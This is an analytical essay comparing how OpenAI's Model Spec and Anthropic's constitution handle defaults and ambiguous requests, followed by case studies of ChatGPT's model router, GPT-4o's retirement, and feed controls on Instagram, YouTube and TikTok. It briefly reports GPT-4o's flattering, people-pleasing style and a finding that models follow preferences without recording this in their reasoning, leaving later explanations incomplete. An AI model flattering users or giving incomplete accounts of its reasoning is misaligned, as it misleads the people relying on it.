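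OpenAI's remedy is to let users ask how the model used context, and the model should answer completely and correctly. Users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. The rule is good, but current models may be unable to follow it. Gema and colleagues found that models often followed a user's preference without recording the decision even in their reasoning, so a model's later explanation may also leave it out.

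The update is more direct about the danger of guessing at deeper wishes. The model should help the user think, and the update rejects both purely literal obedience and a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can say they may regret it, but it shouldn't treat that prediction as the user's decision. In the example of the impatient reader who wishes to read more, the assistant could mention the wish now and then but would keep its answers short until the reader decided otherwise.

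### How Claude should read a request

Anthropic relies less on ranking than OpenAI does. Mowshowitz describes the Spec as a set of rules of action and contrasts it with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. The constitution sets a rough order of trust, from Anthropic to operators (the businesses that build products on Claude) to users, but Anthropic asks Claude to weigh their instructions with judgment instead of applying the order strictly.

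Claude's constitution treats a request as having several layers. Suppose someone asks Claude to fix an error in a program. The immediate request is the fix, but the underlying goal is a working program, so Claude should probably mention a second error it notices. Claude should also follow unstated standards, such as staying in the same programming language. The program belongs to the user, who can insist on a method that Claude thinks clumsy. Claude should also care about the user's wellbeing, including in the long term, which might matter if the user is a student who has stopped learning to program.

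Anthropic wants Claude to interpret instructions "neither too literally nor too liberally". If a user asks Claude to fix one error in a program, not mentioning another that it noticed would be too literal, and rewriting the whole program to make it more elegant would be too liberal. This guidance is sensible but doesn't specify where to draw the line, and two careful people could draw it in different places.

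Many of Claude's behaviours are defaults that operators and users can adjust within Anthropic's limits. Users can ask for crude language or blunt feedback. They can also tell Claude to stop suggesting professional help when discussing personal struggles, provided there is no sign of risk. Claude should scrutinize requests to loosen its defaults more closely than requests to be more careful.

So a novelist who uses Claude should get gentler comments unless she asks for blunt ones. But the dispute in her case was over whether "be honest" was a request for blunt comments. A default applies when a user hasn't stated a preference, but the model still has to decide whether she has stated one.

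### "Make my essay better"

Suppose a student pastes in a scholarship essay and types "make my essay better". She may want the commas fixed, the whole essay rewritten to impress the judges, or advice on improving it herself. Neither document settles this exact request, but their rules point to fairly similar behaviour.

| What else the model knows | GPT under the Model Spec | Claude under the constitution |
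|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Edit lightly, state that assumption, and suggest larger changes separately | Edit for clarity, keep her argument and voice, and mention larger problems |
| She once asked for a "bolder" cover letter | Don't treat that as a lasting preference | Judge whether boldness suits this essay |
| She wrote "grammar only" earlier in the chat | Proceed and correct only the grammar | Do the same, perhaps mentioning a serious flaw in the argument |
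| A tutoring company has forbidden rewriting | Follow the company's rule and give comments | Follow the rule, and tell her that it can't rewrite the essay there |
| The model will also submit the essay | Ask before submitting | Ask, or keep the essay as a draft until she has seen it |

With no other information, both models would probably proceed. Mowshowitz reports that GPT should try to cover the plausible readings of an ambiguous request, and an edited essay with a list of suggestions covers most of them. Under the constitution, Claude would reach a similar answer by considering the student's underlying goal and her right to decide what her essay argues.

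A simple rule for when to ask explains most of the table, though neither company states it this way. Let p be the probability that the model's best guess is wrong, C the cost of a wrong guess, and q the cost of answering a question. The model should ask when

p × C > q

If there is a 40% chance that a light edit is the wrong choice, and discovering this takes the student a minute, guessing wastes 24 seconds of her time on average. A question that takes her 30 seconds to read and answer isn't worth asking. But if the model is about to submit the essay, a wrong guess could lose her the scholarship, so the question is well worth 30 seconds. The model can also guess and state its assumption, which makes a wrong guess quicker to discover. When she reads "I kept your argument and only tightened the sentences", she knows at once whether to object.

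The calculation leaves out a harm that is harder to measure. If the student doesn't know what she wants, a polished draft may decide for her. She might have written about her grandmother instead of her exam results if someone had asked what the essay was for.

The hard part is estimating p. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have overdetermined answers, so they don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Almost anyone would check the bill with changed bank details, for example. An example with a vague request and moderate stakes would be more useful, because a model and its user are most likely to disagree in such cases about whether the model needed to ask.

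### Do models ask or guess?

Models have tended to guess what users mean rather than ask. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) compared human conversations with logs of people talking to AI models. The models started a clarification about a third as often as the humans did, and made follow-up requests about one-sixteenth as often. Early misunderstandings also predicted later breakdowns. The models are now old, and their users mostly brought different tasks from those in the human conversations, so the exact ratios matter less than the finding that models asked less often.

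One likely cause is that developers commonly train models on ratings of single answers. A rater who sees only the next message will often prefer a finished essay to a question about the essay, even if the question would have led to a better essay. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated how a conversation might continue after each possible reply, and rewarded a small open model for replies that helped the conversation as a whole.

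They then had 201 people write a document with an AI model. Those who worked with the retrained model were 17.6% more satisfied and finished in 10.4% less time. This is good evidence that well-chosen questions can save more time than they take, although the training could also have improved the model's replies in other ways.

On a separate set of reading-comprehension questions in the same paper, the retrained model asked for clarification in about half of the ambiguous cases, compared with about one in six for the original. But it also asked for clarification on more of the questions that were already clear. A model that is more willing to ask will usually do so more often in both cases, unless it also gets better at recognising ambiguity.

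Stopping to ask causes more delay when the model works alone for hours, since a question asked overnight may hold up the job until morning. The constitution therefore encourages Claude to find ways to ask while continuing other work, or to make its choices clear and reversible. OpenAI likewise expects a model working as an agent to fill in missing details itself, while carefully controlling its effects on the real world. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking in ChatGPT could show a plan at the start so that users could redirect it partway through. Users can then correct the model's interpretation without making it wait for an answer.

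### Changing a default, and being unable to

The quickest way to change a default is to type an instruction in the chat, such as "only fix the grammar". Such an instruction is precise, and both companies' rules give it priority over anything the model has inferred. But the student has to repeat it in the next chat unless the assistant remembers it, and memory has the problems described earlier.

Custom instructions apply across chats, so they suit preferences that rarely change. If the student wrote "When I ask you to improve my writing, keep my argument and list your changes," she would not have to repeat the request. Claude has a similar setting. But people write these instructions with one situation in mind. The student may forget hers and later wonder why the assistant won't suggest a better argument for a history paper.

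Personality presets take less effort. ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone in the personalisation settings, and adjust features such as warmth and the use of emoji. Claude has offered a choice of writing styles since 2024. But a preset bundles several traits together, so a user who wants brief answers may also get a brisk tone they didn't ask for. None of the ordinary presets specifies how extensively to rewrite an essay.

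An operator or developer can block some of these changes. Under the constitution, an operator can change or restrict Claude's defaults and can expand or limit what users may change. Under the Spec, a developer's instruction takes priority over a user's when the two conflict. If a tutoring company tells the model never to rewrite students' work, a student can't undo this by asking, choosing a preset or explaining that her teacher allows it.

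A student using a tutoring site may not know about a rule its developer has set. OpenAI acknowledges that users may be unaware of developers' messages and that users and developers may have different goals. It gives developers broad latitude because it expects those who restrict users too much to lose out in an open market. That competition may protect a student who chose the site herself, but not one whose school chose it. Anthropic requires Claude to tell users what it can't help with in a given product, even if it can't say why, so that they can look for help elsewhere. This modest protection at least lets the student see that someone has made a choice for her.

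### Who can contest the rule itself

All of these controls change the default for one person. A user who thinks assistants in general rewrite too much has to persuade the company. OpenAI makes some of this easier by placing the Spec in the public domain, posting its text on GitHub (a site for sharing files and tracking changes to them), and keeping a changelog. Mowshowitz could use these records to show that OpenAI had demoted its rule on controlling side effects from a root rule to a user-level one, and to object. But critics have no right to a reply, and no outside body can order a change.

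OpenAI went further in 2025 with an exercise it calls collective alignment. It asked just over 1,000 people from 19 countries to rank possible answers to prompts on which people's values differ, and to explain their rankings. OpenAI then compared these rankings with the ones the Spec implied. The two mostly agreed, and OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals for changing the Spec.

OpenAI adopted several of the proposals in the September 12, 2025 version of the Model Spec, mostly as clearer wording. Its notes on that version describe "several other improvements" based on this public input, alongside larger changes that had other origins. OpenAI rejected a proposal to let models tailor political content on request, citing the risk of large-scale political targeting. It postponed a proposal to allow sexual content for adults, saying it agreed in principle but needed to do more research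 and product work first.

Publishing the refusals was useful because outsiders can judge the reasons. A ban on tailored political content is reasonable to keep even if most participants would drop it, since it often protects people other than the ones making the request. But OpenAI chose the prompts and had the final say on every proposal. The participants judged answers to contentious questions, so the exercise was unlikely to reveal whether people disliked how assistants edit essays.

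In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for an AI model, and trained a test model on the results. Anthropic later added one principle from this work, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution it then used for Claude. For the 2026 constitution, it sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. The experts aren't a sample of the people the defaults affect, though they may well spot problems that a poll would miss.

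Independent standards might eventually give critics something to appeal to. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, note that little independent guidance exists on how to write such documents, and offer some, along with eight open problems. Tests matter too, because a company can adopt a good rule that its models don't follow. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, released tests of how well models follow OpenAI's Spec. Outsiders could use such tests to tell whether a complaint is about a bad rule or a model that broke a good one.

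### Should developers set the defaults?

The companies argue that an assistant needs defaults because it has to do something when the user hasn't said what they want. OpenAI gives the example of a request for code, which the model could answer with a full explanation or with code alone. It argues that deciding this from general principles each time is impractical and makes the model less predictable. A written default lets users learn what to expect and developers plan around it. OpenAI adds that most of the Spec consists of guidelines that users and developers can override.

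Fairness is another argument for central defaults. A rule such as "don't turn one request into a lasting preference" protects everybody, including people who have never heard of the Model Spec. If OpenAI left this to individual settings, only users who found the setting would benefit.

Critics reply that the freedom to override a default helps only users who know about it. The student can't ask for comments instead of a rewrite if she doesn't realize that the assistant chose between them. This objection applies most strongly to user-level defaults, because users must give an explicit instruction to change them. Few people will read a long document to find out what they can ask for.

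The objection applies only partly to OpenAI's guidelines, because context can override them without any action by the user. But the override then depends on the model's interpretation of the context, so the student who never learned about the default may get an answer based on an inference she doesn't know about either. This is an improvement if the inference is right, but if it is wrong, she can't challenge it any more easily than she could the default.

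The October update went further in this direction by removing most of the Spec's detailed guidance on style, on the principle that style should adapt to each person's preferences. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the update as part of a shift from interpreting specific instructions towards understanding people's intentions. This is probably right for users who give the model enough evidence of their preferences, since a fixed rule on style would suit many people badly. New users still get a default style, and the Spec now explains less about where it comes from.

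On the day it published the update, OpenAI also made GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT more concise and less flattering for users who were signed out or on the free and cheapest paid plans. Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces the announcement, which says the main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. A free-plan user who preferred the longer answers would find no rule about length to dispute in the Spec, and would have to realize that the default had changed before asking for the old style back.

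## ChatGPT's choice of model and the users who never change it

ChatGPT's defaults also cover how long it spends on a question before answering. A faster model answers almost at once, while a reasoning model first works through the problem step by step, which takes longer but usually helps with hard questions. Suppose a man asks, "Should I repair my twelve-year-old boiler or replace it?" His question doesn't show whether he wants a rule of thumb because the plumber is at the door or a careful comparison of costs over ten years.

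In August 2025 OpenAI gave the choice of model in ChatGPT to software called a router, which it has since withdrawn. The episode produced some of the few public figures on how many people change a default in an AI assistant.

### How the router decided

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picked between them. The router chose based on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the tools needed, and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". It therefore had to estimate both how hard a question was and how much thought the user wanted. These can differ. For example, the man may want a quick answer to the boiler question even though it is fairly hard.

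OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. A switch works as a correction, because someone who gets a quick answer and then picks the reasoning model probably wanted more thought. But according to the launch announcement, only paying users could select the reasoning model from the menu. The router may therefore have learned what everyone wanted partly from a minority who paid and took the trouble to switch.

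Users could override the router for one question by asking ChatGPT to think hard, if they knew this worked and realised they had got the fast model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), ChatGPT told users which model was active if they asked. As a safety measure, from October 2025 OpenAI also sent conversations that showed signs of acute distress to GPT-5 Instant, its fast model, even if the user had selected a different non-reasoning model.

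### What Altman's figures show

Three days after the launch, Willison (2025) quoted figures from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, on daily use of reasoning models. The share of users had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on Plus, the $20-a-month plan. Willison said this showed how few people had used the old menu to upgrade from GPT-4o, the previous default.

The figures don't isolate the effect of the router. OpenAI limited how much free users could use GPT-5 and was still extending full reasoning to them, so the figures for free users partly reflect what they had access to. GPT-5 was also new, and people may have tested it with harder questions than usual. OpenAI removed several older models the day it launched GPT-5, which forced some users to change their habits. There was no control group of similar users who kept the old menu, and the figures don't separate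 people the router sent to a reasoning model from people who chose one.

The usage figures also don't show whether anyone wanted the extra reasoning. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the router, the software that switches between models, was broken at launch and sent some questions to the wrong model. Still, Plus subscribers could already pick a reasoning model before the launch, and 17% of them started using one daily within days of it. The router probably explains a good part of that increase.

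### From a router to a slider

OpenAI soon let users choose between "Fast", "Thinking" and "Auto", which left the choice of model to the router. It then changed the defaults and controls several more times.

| Date | What OpenAI did | Effect on someone who changed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Gave paying users a setting for thinking time, with a shorter default | Plus users got less thinking from the reasoning model |
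| December 2025 | Removed the router from Free and Go, the cheapest paid plan | The fast model answered every question |
| January and February 2026 | Shortened the standard thinking time twice | The reasoning model thought for less time |
| August 2026 | Gave Plus and Pro users a slider for thinking time, and Free and Go users a "Think" button | Free and Go users still had to ask for more thought |
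| September 2026 | Ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro | ChatGPT stopped adding reasoning on its own |

The December change removed an automatic option without adding a new one, since free users could already select the reasoning model themselves. OpenAI's stated reason was to maximise choice. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to cost, and its subheading says OpenAI was betting that people wouldn't notice. If free users returned to their old habits, daily use of reasoning models would have fallen from about 7% towards 1%, but OpenAI's notes give no figure.

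The slider and the button remain the main controls, although ChatGPT can still switch models for safety. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) recommends moving the slider up for planning, research and decisions that need more thought. On phones, paying users can also hold down the send button to choose a model for one message. This sensibly leaves their default unchanged, since a choice made for one message may not be a lasting preference.

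Users now have more control over how much ChatGPT thinks, but those who never use that control get a quick answer even when they would have wanted a careful one.

Users who did choose a setting have sometimes lost it. When OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time in January 2026, it also mistakenly shortened the "Extended" setting, which people had chosen to get more thinking, and didn't restore it for 25 days. In March it dropped a personality preset called "Nerdy" and moved everyone who had chosen it to the default. The same problem arises with feed settings that revert, the subject of *Bits of Freedom v. Meta*.

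### GPT-4o leaves, returns and leaves again

The GPT-5 launch also changed ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI described GPT-5 as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o and less inclined to use emojis. Some users had liked GPT-4o's warmth and were upset to lose it, though many people would call the change an improvement, especially after GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025.

Users protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for all paying subscribers within about a week. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some Plus and Pro users had needed more time to move their creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's conversational style.

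On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave users 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. Business customers could keep it until April 3 in custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT configured for a particular purpose (OpenAI, *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, 2026). The company said that its newer models offered more warmth and customisation, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

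The 0.1% figure is hard to interpret because most users couldn't choose GPT-4o. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that only paying subscribers had the model menu, and OpenAI doesn't say whether its figure includes everyone else. If, for illustration, 100 million people used ChatGPT on a given day and 5 million of them paid, 0.1% of all users would be 100,000 people, or 2% of those who could choose. That would still be a small minority, but 20 times OpenAI's figure.

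### How strong defaults are

Research outside AI also finds that defaults have a large effect on average. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons involving 73,675 people. Each compared people who were given an option by default with people who had to opt in, measuring how many ended up with the option or how much they gave or invested. The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. For yes-or-no choices, making an option the default raised its uptake by about 27 percentage points.

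The results varied widely. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 found a significant effect in the expected direction, ten found no significant effect, and two found an effect in the opposite direction. About 98% of the variation reflected differences between the studies that chance couldn't explain. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) adds that recent research has found smaller and less consistent effects. So the average can't predict how many people would keep a particular setting in ChatGPT.

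Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three reasons why people keep defaults:

- Ease. Keeping the default takes no effort.
- Endorsement. People take the default as a recommendation from whoever set it.
- Endowment. People treat the default as what they already have, so it becomes the reference point for judging the alternatives.

Defaults had larger effects when people took them as a recommendation (endorsement) or as something they already had (endowment). A "Think" button in ChatGPT mostly reduces the effort of switching, so the man with the boiler may still assume that OpenAI has picked the right setting for him, or see a thirty-second wait as a loss because he is used to instant answers.

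Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, examined internal documents that emerged from American lawsuits against social media companies. Meta had correctly projected that 99% of teenagers would not use an optional feature reminding them to take a break. Many of the safety tools that Meta and TikTok offered were used by fewer than 2% of minors.

These figures probably exaggerate how rarely people would correct an AI assistant. A break reminder interrupts something a teenager is enjoying, while a user who wants better answers gains something from changing a setting. The companies also had reasons not to make their tools too effective. TikTok's leaders, for example, initially required that new screen-time tools reduce use of the app by no more than 5%.

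### How many people a correction reaches

An invented example shows how quickly the numbers shrink. Suppose an assistant has 1,000 users and misreads how much thought 300 of them want. Of those, 40% notice, 10% of the people who notice change the setting, and 70% of the changes last. The number of people put right is:

1,000 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.1 × 0.7 = 8.4

Of the 300 people who are misread, 120 notice, 12 act, and about 8 get what they wanted. The other 292 stay misread, even though the control usually works.

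Suppose the developer improves the default so that it misreads 270 people instead of 300. This helps 30 people without requiring them to do anything. Making the problem easier to notice would not help as many on its own, because even if all 300 people noticed it, only 21 would end up with a lasting correction. To help 30 people by making the setting easier to change, the developer would have to get about 36% of those who notice the problem to act, instead of 10%.

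The comparison somewhat understates the value of controls. The 8 people who make a lasting correction may be the ones the misreading bothered most, so helping them may do more good per person. A new default can also harm people the old one suited. The net gain of 30 might come from helping 50 people and newly misreading 20, who would need a control to restore the old behavior.

Corrections can also improve the default, as when OpenAI trained its router on users' switches between models. The 12 people who act would then help others who want similar things. But if most of the 12 are programmers who like long deliberation, a default based on their choices may be a poor fit for someone who wants a quick answer.

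### Does keeping a default show contentment?

Perhaps most people keep a default because it suits them, in which case low use of a control isn't a problem. This must be true of many ChatGPT users. OpenAI says it shortened the thinking time in January 2026 after observing that users preferred faster responses, and that observation is better evidence of what they want than the fact that they left a setting unchanged.

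An organ donation experiment described in *The Limits of Defaults* shows why keeping a default is, on its own, weak evidence of preferring it. When donation was the default, 82% of participants chose to donate. When it wasn't, 42% did, so 58% kept the default of not donating. Because 82% and 58% add up to 140%, at least 40% of people would have kept whichever default they got, assuming the two groups were alike.

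A third group had to choose without any default, and 79% agreed to donate. The donation rate under the opt-out default was within three percentage points of that. Under the opt-in default, 58% of people ended up as non-donors, but only 21% of the third group refused. Nearly two-thirds of those who kept the opt-in default would therefore probably have agreed to donate if asked directly. Most people kept the default in both cases, so counting how many did so wouldn't have shown which default better matched people's wishes.

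ChatGPT users have an advantage over the people in that experiment, because they see the results of a default every day and can learn to dislike them. But they see only the answer they got. If the man with the boiler gets a quick, plausible recommendation to replace it, he won't know that a longer analysis would have favoured a cheap repair.

The GPT-4o protest shows that users who never change the default can also strongly approve of it. Until August 2025, someone who loved GPT-4o and someone who had never heard of another model both kept the default. OpenAI could hardly have distinguished them by their settings, and the difference became obvious only when it removed the model.

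Asking people to choose gives better evidence of what they want than seeing that they left a default unchanged. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that more than 70% of people using ChatGPT's health feature had chosen to let it use their connected health data without asking each time. OpenAI then made this the normal default for new connections. However, new users who want to be asked each time before ChatGPT uses their medical data now have to find the setting.

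### What a protest can win

Users who object to a default can also protest together, which can work as an informal appeal because it puts the dispute before the people who run the company. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made specific demands of those responsible for AI systems. The study excluded general online discussion and does not cover the GPT-4o protest, but its findings help explain how that protest turned out.

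Some of the quickest successes came when the harm was immediate, one institution was clearly responsible, and an alternative was easy to adopt. In 2020 an algorithm lowered nearly 40% of British students' A-level grades, which decide university places. After protests, the government went back to teachers' assessments within days. The loss of GPT-4o was much less serious but just as easy to trace to one decision, and OpenAI still had the old model. Users had a similar success in September 2025, when OpenAI postponed retiring ChatGPT's older voice mode after hearing that some people were fond of it.

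Demands that threaten an institution's main interests are less successful. The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems attracted wide attention, but Pi and colleagues classify its outcome as symbolic or none. Bringing back an old model for paying customers cost OpenAI far less than a pause would have.

The GPT-4o protesters' success was also narrower than the students'. The British government restored grades for everyone, including students who had never complained, while OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users and left free users on the new default. Pi and colleagues describe a common tactic of making exceptions for the people who complain while leaving the system largely unchanged. OpenAI's concession had a similar effect, whether or not the company intended it.

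The protesters also had no way to enforce what they had won. Enforcement is difficult even with a court's help. In Idaho, people who received disability care sued in 2012 over a formula that set their budgets, and a 2017 settlement required the state to replace it. A court held the state in contempt in 2025, but by 2026 the state had still not fully replaced the formula. GPT-4o's users had only Altman's promise of plenty of notice, and OpenAI could decide that 15 days was enough.

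The protest may have had a more lasting effect on later models. OpenAI says the feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led to more ways of customising ChatGPT. Changes to the models themselves also reach people who never protested or opened the settings.

Those people didn't necessarily want a warmer assistant, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes GPT-4o as known for its people-pleasing style, and some users had become attached to it. Users happy with GPT-5's cooler tone had no reason to campaign for it. To find out how many there were, OpenAI would have had to survey a representative sample of users, or give randomly chosen groups different defaults and see which they preferred.

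## Instagram's editable interest list and YouTube's feedback buttons

Instagram's Your Algorithm feature, introduced in December 2025, shows users a list of the interests Instagram has inferred from their behaviour and lets them edit it. YouTube has long offered cruder controls, such as a "Not interested" button, but researchers have tested them far more thoroughly than Instagram's list.

### How Instagram puts an interest into words

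Instagram places every post on a kind of map where similar posts sit close together. A post's coordinates, known as an embedding, are numbers that people can't interpret. In a June 2026 post reproduced in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, explains that language models can now describe a cluster of posts in ordinary language. For example, a photo of an actor's outfit lies near a video about menswear by the actor's stylist, and both lie near the topic "men's fashion".

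Instagram shows users a short summary of the topics it infers they like. Hypebeast's *Instagram Launches “Your Algorithm” Controls for Reels* (2025) gives the example "Lately you've been into creativity, sports hype, fitness motivation, and skateboarding." Users can ask for more or less of a topic, or type in a new one.

The feature began in the United States with Reels, Instagram's short videos. Instagram added it to the Explore page on April 15, 2026 and to the main feed on June 10, according to the company's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated). One list covers all three, so users don't have to repeat a correction in each part of the app. Some posts now carry a label such as "From Running", which users can tap to change that preference. This is better than a settings page alone, because people see the system's interpretation next to the post it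 led Instagram to show.

Suppose a runner injures her knee and finds it upsetting to watch other people train. She can tap "From Running" and ask for less, without knowing anything about embeddings. But some requests are impossible. Engadget's *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026* points out that users can't ask for fewer ads, and Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, adds that they can't ask for more posts from accounts they follow. Mosseri says Instagram is working on requests for particular people, moods and types of content. (In the European Union, users also have a legal right to a feed without profiling, which was at issue in *Bits of Freedom v. Meta*.)

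TikTok's Manage Topics tool has sliders for broad categories such as travel and current affairs. According to Search Engine Land, these categories are generic, while Instagram's list is different for each user. The runner might therefore have to turn down a whole category to avoid one sport, and the sliders wouldn't show her what TikTok had concluded about her. TikTok also has keyword filters. A filter on "marathon" is a clear rule, but it could miss a race video that doesn't include the word.

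### Why running videos may remain after "running" goes

A topic label describes part of what the system has learned, but other software ranks the posts. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists some of what the Facebook feed model predicts, such as whether someone will like a post or join a group. The model's inputs include how many seconds the person has spent on posts about each topic, how many groups they belong to, and what they have liked in the past 30 days. Removing a topic from a list doesn't erase all of this data.

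A simplified formula shows what can happen. It is an illustration, not Meta's own:

score(v) = Σ wₖ · pₖ(v) + λ · s(v)

Here pₖ(v) is the predicted probability that the user will take action k on video v, such as watching to the end, and wₖ is the weight the platform gives that action. The term s(v) measures how well the video fits what the user has asked for, and λ sets how much those requests count.

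Suppose the system initially gives the runner's recommendations these scores: 0.60 for a marathon video, 0.55 for a video about treating runners' knees and 0.30 for a pottery video. Her request for less running lowers the marathon video's score by 0.40, to 0.20. But the system has classified the knee video under health, so its score stays at 0.55 and it now ranks first, even though it is also about runners.

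*CTRL-Rec* (2025) describes a research system that combines users' requests with their engagement. A language model judges how well items fit a plain-language request, and the system adds these judgments to its usual predictions. The request also affects retrieval, the earlier step in which a recommender picks a manageable set of candidates from possibly billions of items. This matters for new interests because asking for pottery achieves little if the system never retrieves pottery videos to rank. Asking a language model about every item would be far too slow, so the researchers trained a faster model to imitate its judgments.

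The runner can't see or set λ, so she doesn't know how much weight her request gets relative to her behaviour. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) asks what should happen when a request and behaviour conflict, and imagines someone who reads about an illness for two weeks while a friend is being tested for it. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

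Facebook's version of the feature lets users make requests in their own words, which Meta says it combines with existing signals. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*, reports that interests users add get extra weight only for a limited period. Facebook's "Show more" and "Show less" buttons, introduced in 2022, also changed a post's ranking only temporarily (Thurrott, *Facebook Gives Users More Control Over Their Newsfeed*).

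A time limit makes sense for an added interest. If the runner asks for pottery and then skips every pottery video, she has probably lost interest, or never had much. A limit makes less sense for a topic she has asked to avoid, since she would have to keep repeating the request. Instagram didn't say in its announcement how long either kind of change lasts.

Another approach is to let users see and change the ranking itself. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed that does this for users of the social network Bluesky. This approach should give users a more accurate picture of how the system works than a list of topics can, but it also requires more effort from them.

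### Mozilla's experiment with YouTube's buttons

The largest independent test of such controls is *Does This Button Work?* (2022), by Ricks and McCrosky of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They studied 22,722 volunteers who had installed RegretsReporter, a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos and recorded what YouTube recommended afterwards. The data covered about 568 million videos and, according to Screen Rant, dates from between December 2021 and June 2022.

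Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, the quantitative part of the study, describes how Mozilla randomly assigned participants to groups. All participants saw the same button, but the signal it sent to YouTube depended on their group. In each of four groups, pressing the button sent one of YouTube's own forms of feedback, such as a dislike. In a control group, it sent nothing, which showed how often YouTube would have recommended similar videos without feedback.

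A "bad recommendation" was one too similar to a video the participant had rejected. Research assistants compared about 40,000 pairs of videos, and Mozilla used their judgments to train a model that estimated similarity for the rest. The table gives the share of bad recommendations that each signal prevented, relative to the control group.

| Signal sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations prevented |
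|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% |
| Dislike | 12% |
| Not interested | 11% |

The model estimated that about 23 in every 1,000 recommendations in the control group were bad. If the percentages in the table hold for recommendations in general, "Don't recommend channel" would reduce this to about 13 and "Not interested" to about 20. These two reduced figures are rough because the percentages come from pairs that an early version of the model had selected as likely to be similar.

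"Don't recommend channel" was much better at reducing videos from the rejected channel itself, which fell from about 0.4% of later recommendations to 0.1%. The buttons also had more effect on YouTube's homepage than on the sidebar next to a video. Mozilla suggests that YouTube may give feedback less weight there because it can use the video the person is watching to choose recommendations.

One participant removed from their watch history a video about a grandmother who ate cookie dough every week. A week later, YouTube was recommending videos about a father who ate 25 packs of silica gel and a student who ate 108 gummy antacids. It was still recommending similar videos three months after the removal.

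A YouTube spokesperson quoted by Bonggolto, in *Your YouTube dislikes don't really change anything, study finds*, said the study didn't "take into account how our systems actually work". The objection has some merit, because someone who blocks a news channel may still want the same news from another channel, and Mozilla would have counted a similar video as a failure. But this reasoning applies less to "Not interested", which names no channel and had the smallest effect. The volunteers were probably unusually dissatisfied with YouTube, since they had installed a tool for studying bad recommendations. Because they were randomly assigned to groups, their dissatisfaction can't easily explain the differences between the groups, though the effects might be different for typical users.

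Mozilla recommended labeling buttons with their effect, such as "Block future recommendations on this topic", instead of the user's feeling. Users could then tell whether a button had worked.

### What later audits found

Later research found the "Not interested" button more effective. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) used automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average. These accounts pressed the button repeatedly and had no other interests, while Mozilla's volunteers had ordinary viewing histories and pressed it when they chose to. The button may therefore work for persistent users but disappoint most people.

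Kaplan, Patel and colleagues tested TikTok's equivalent in *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026). They ran the mobile app on simulated phones and trained accounts on cooking, fitness or sports betting by watching 25 videos from a search and every relevant video in the feed. Videos on the trained topic then made up 44.5% of the next 200 for cooking and for betting, and 38% for fitness. In accounts where they skipped every video, the shares were 8.5% for cooking and 1.5% each for fitness and betting.

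The researchers then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to compare different responses from the same starting point. In a first test, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed if an account kept watching, 16% if it skipped everything, and 4.75% if it marked cooking videos "Not Interested". In ten of 15 further runs on the three topics, the button reduced the topic's share of the feed more than skipping did. The other five showed no significant difference.

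These gains didn't always last. When accounts went back to watching the topic, it returned in 11 of the 15 runs for those that had been skipping it and in five for those that had used the button. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, meaning the account saw significantly more of the topic than a matching account that kept rejecting it.

A relapse can be the right response by TikTok. Someone who rejected cooking videos in March may enjoy them in June, and a feed that ignored this would be following an outdated preference. But someone trying to give up gambling may watch a betting video because they are struggling to stop. Watching should count as a change of mind in the first case but not in the second. Users could make this distinction themselves if they could choose between "less for now" and "never, even if I watch it", which would also let the runner decide how long her request should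 last.

### The missing tests of interest lists

Kaplan and colleagues didn't test TikTok's topic sliders, and there appears to be no published independent test of the sliders or of Your Algorithm. Instagram and TikTok also don't appear to have published how many people use these controls. Social Media Today's *Instagram rolls out algorithm control option to all English speaking users* predicts that most people won't use them, based on how they have treated earlier controls.

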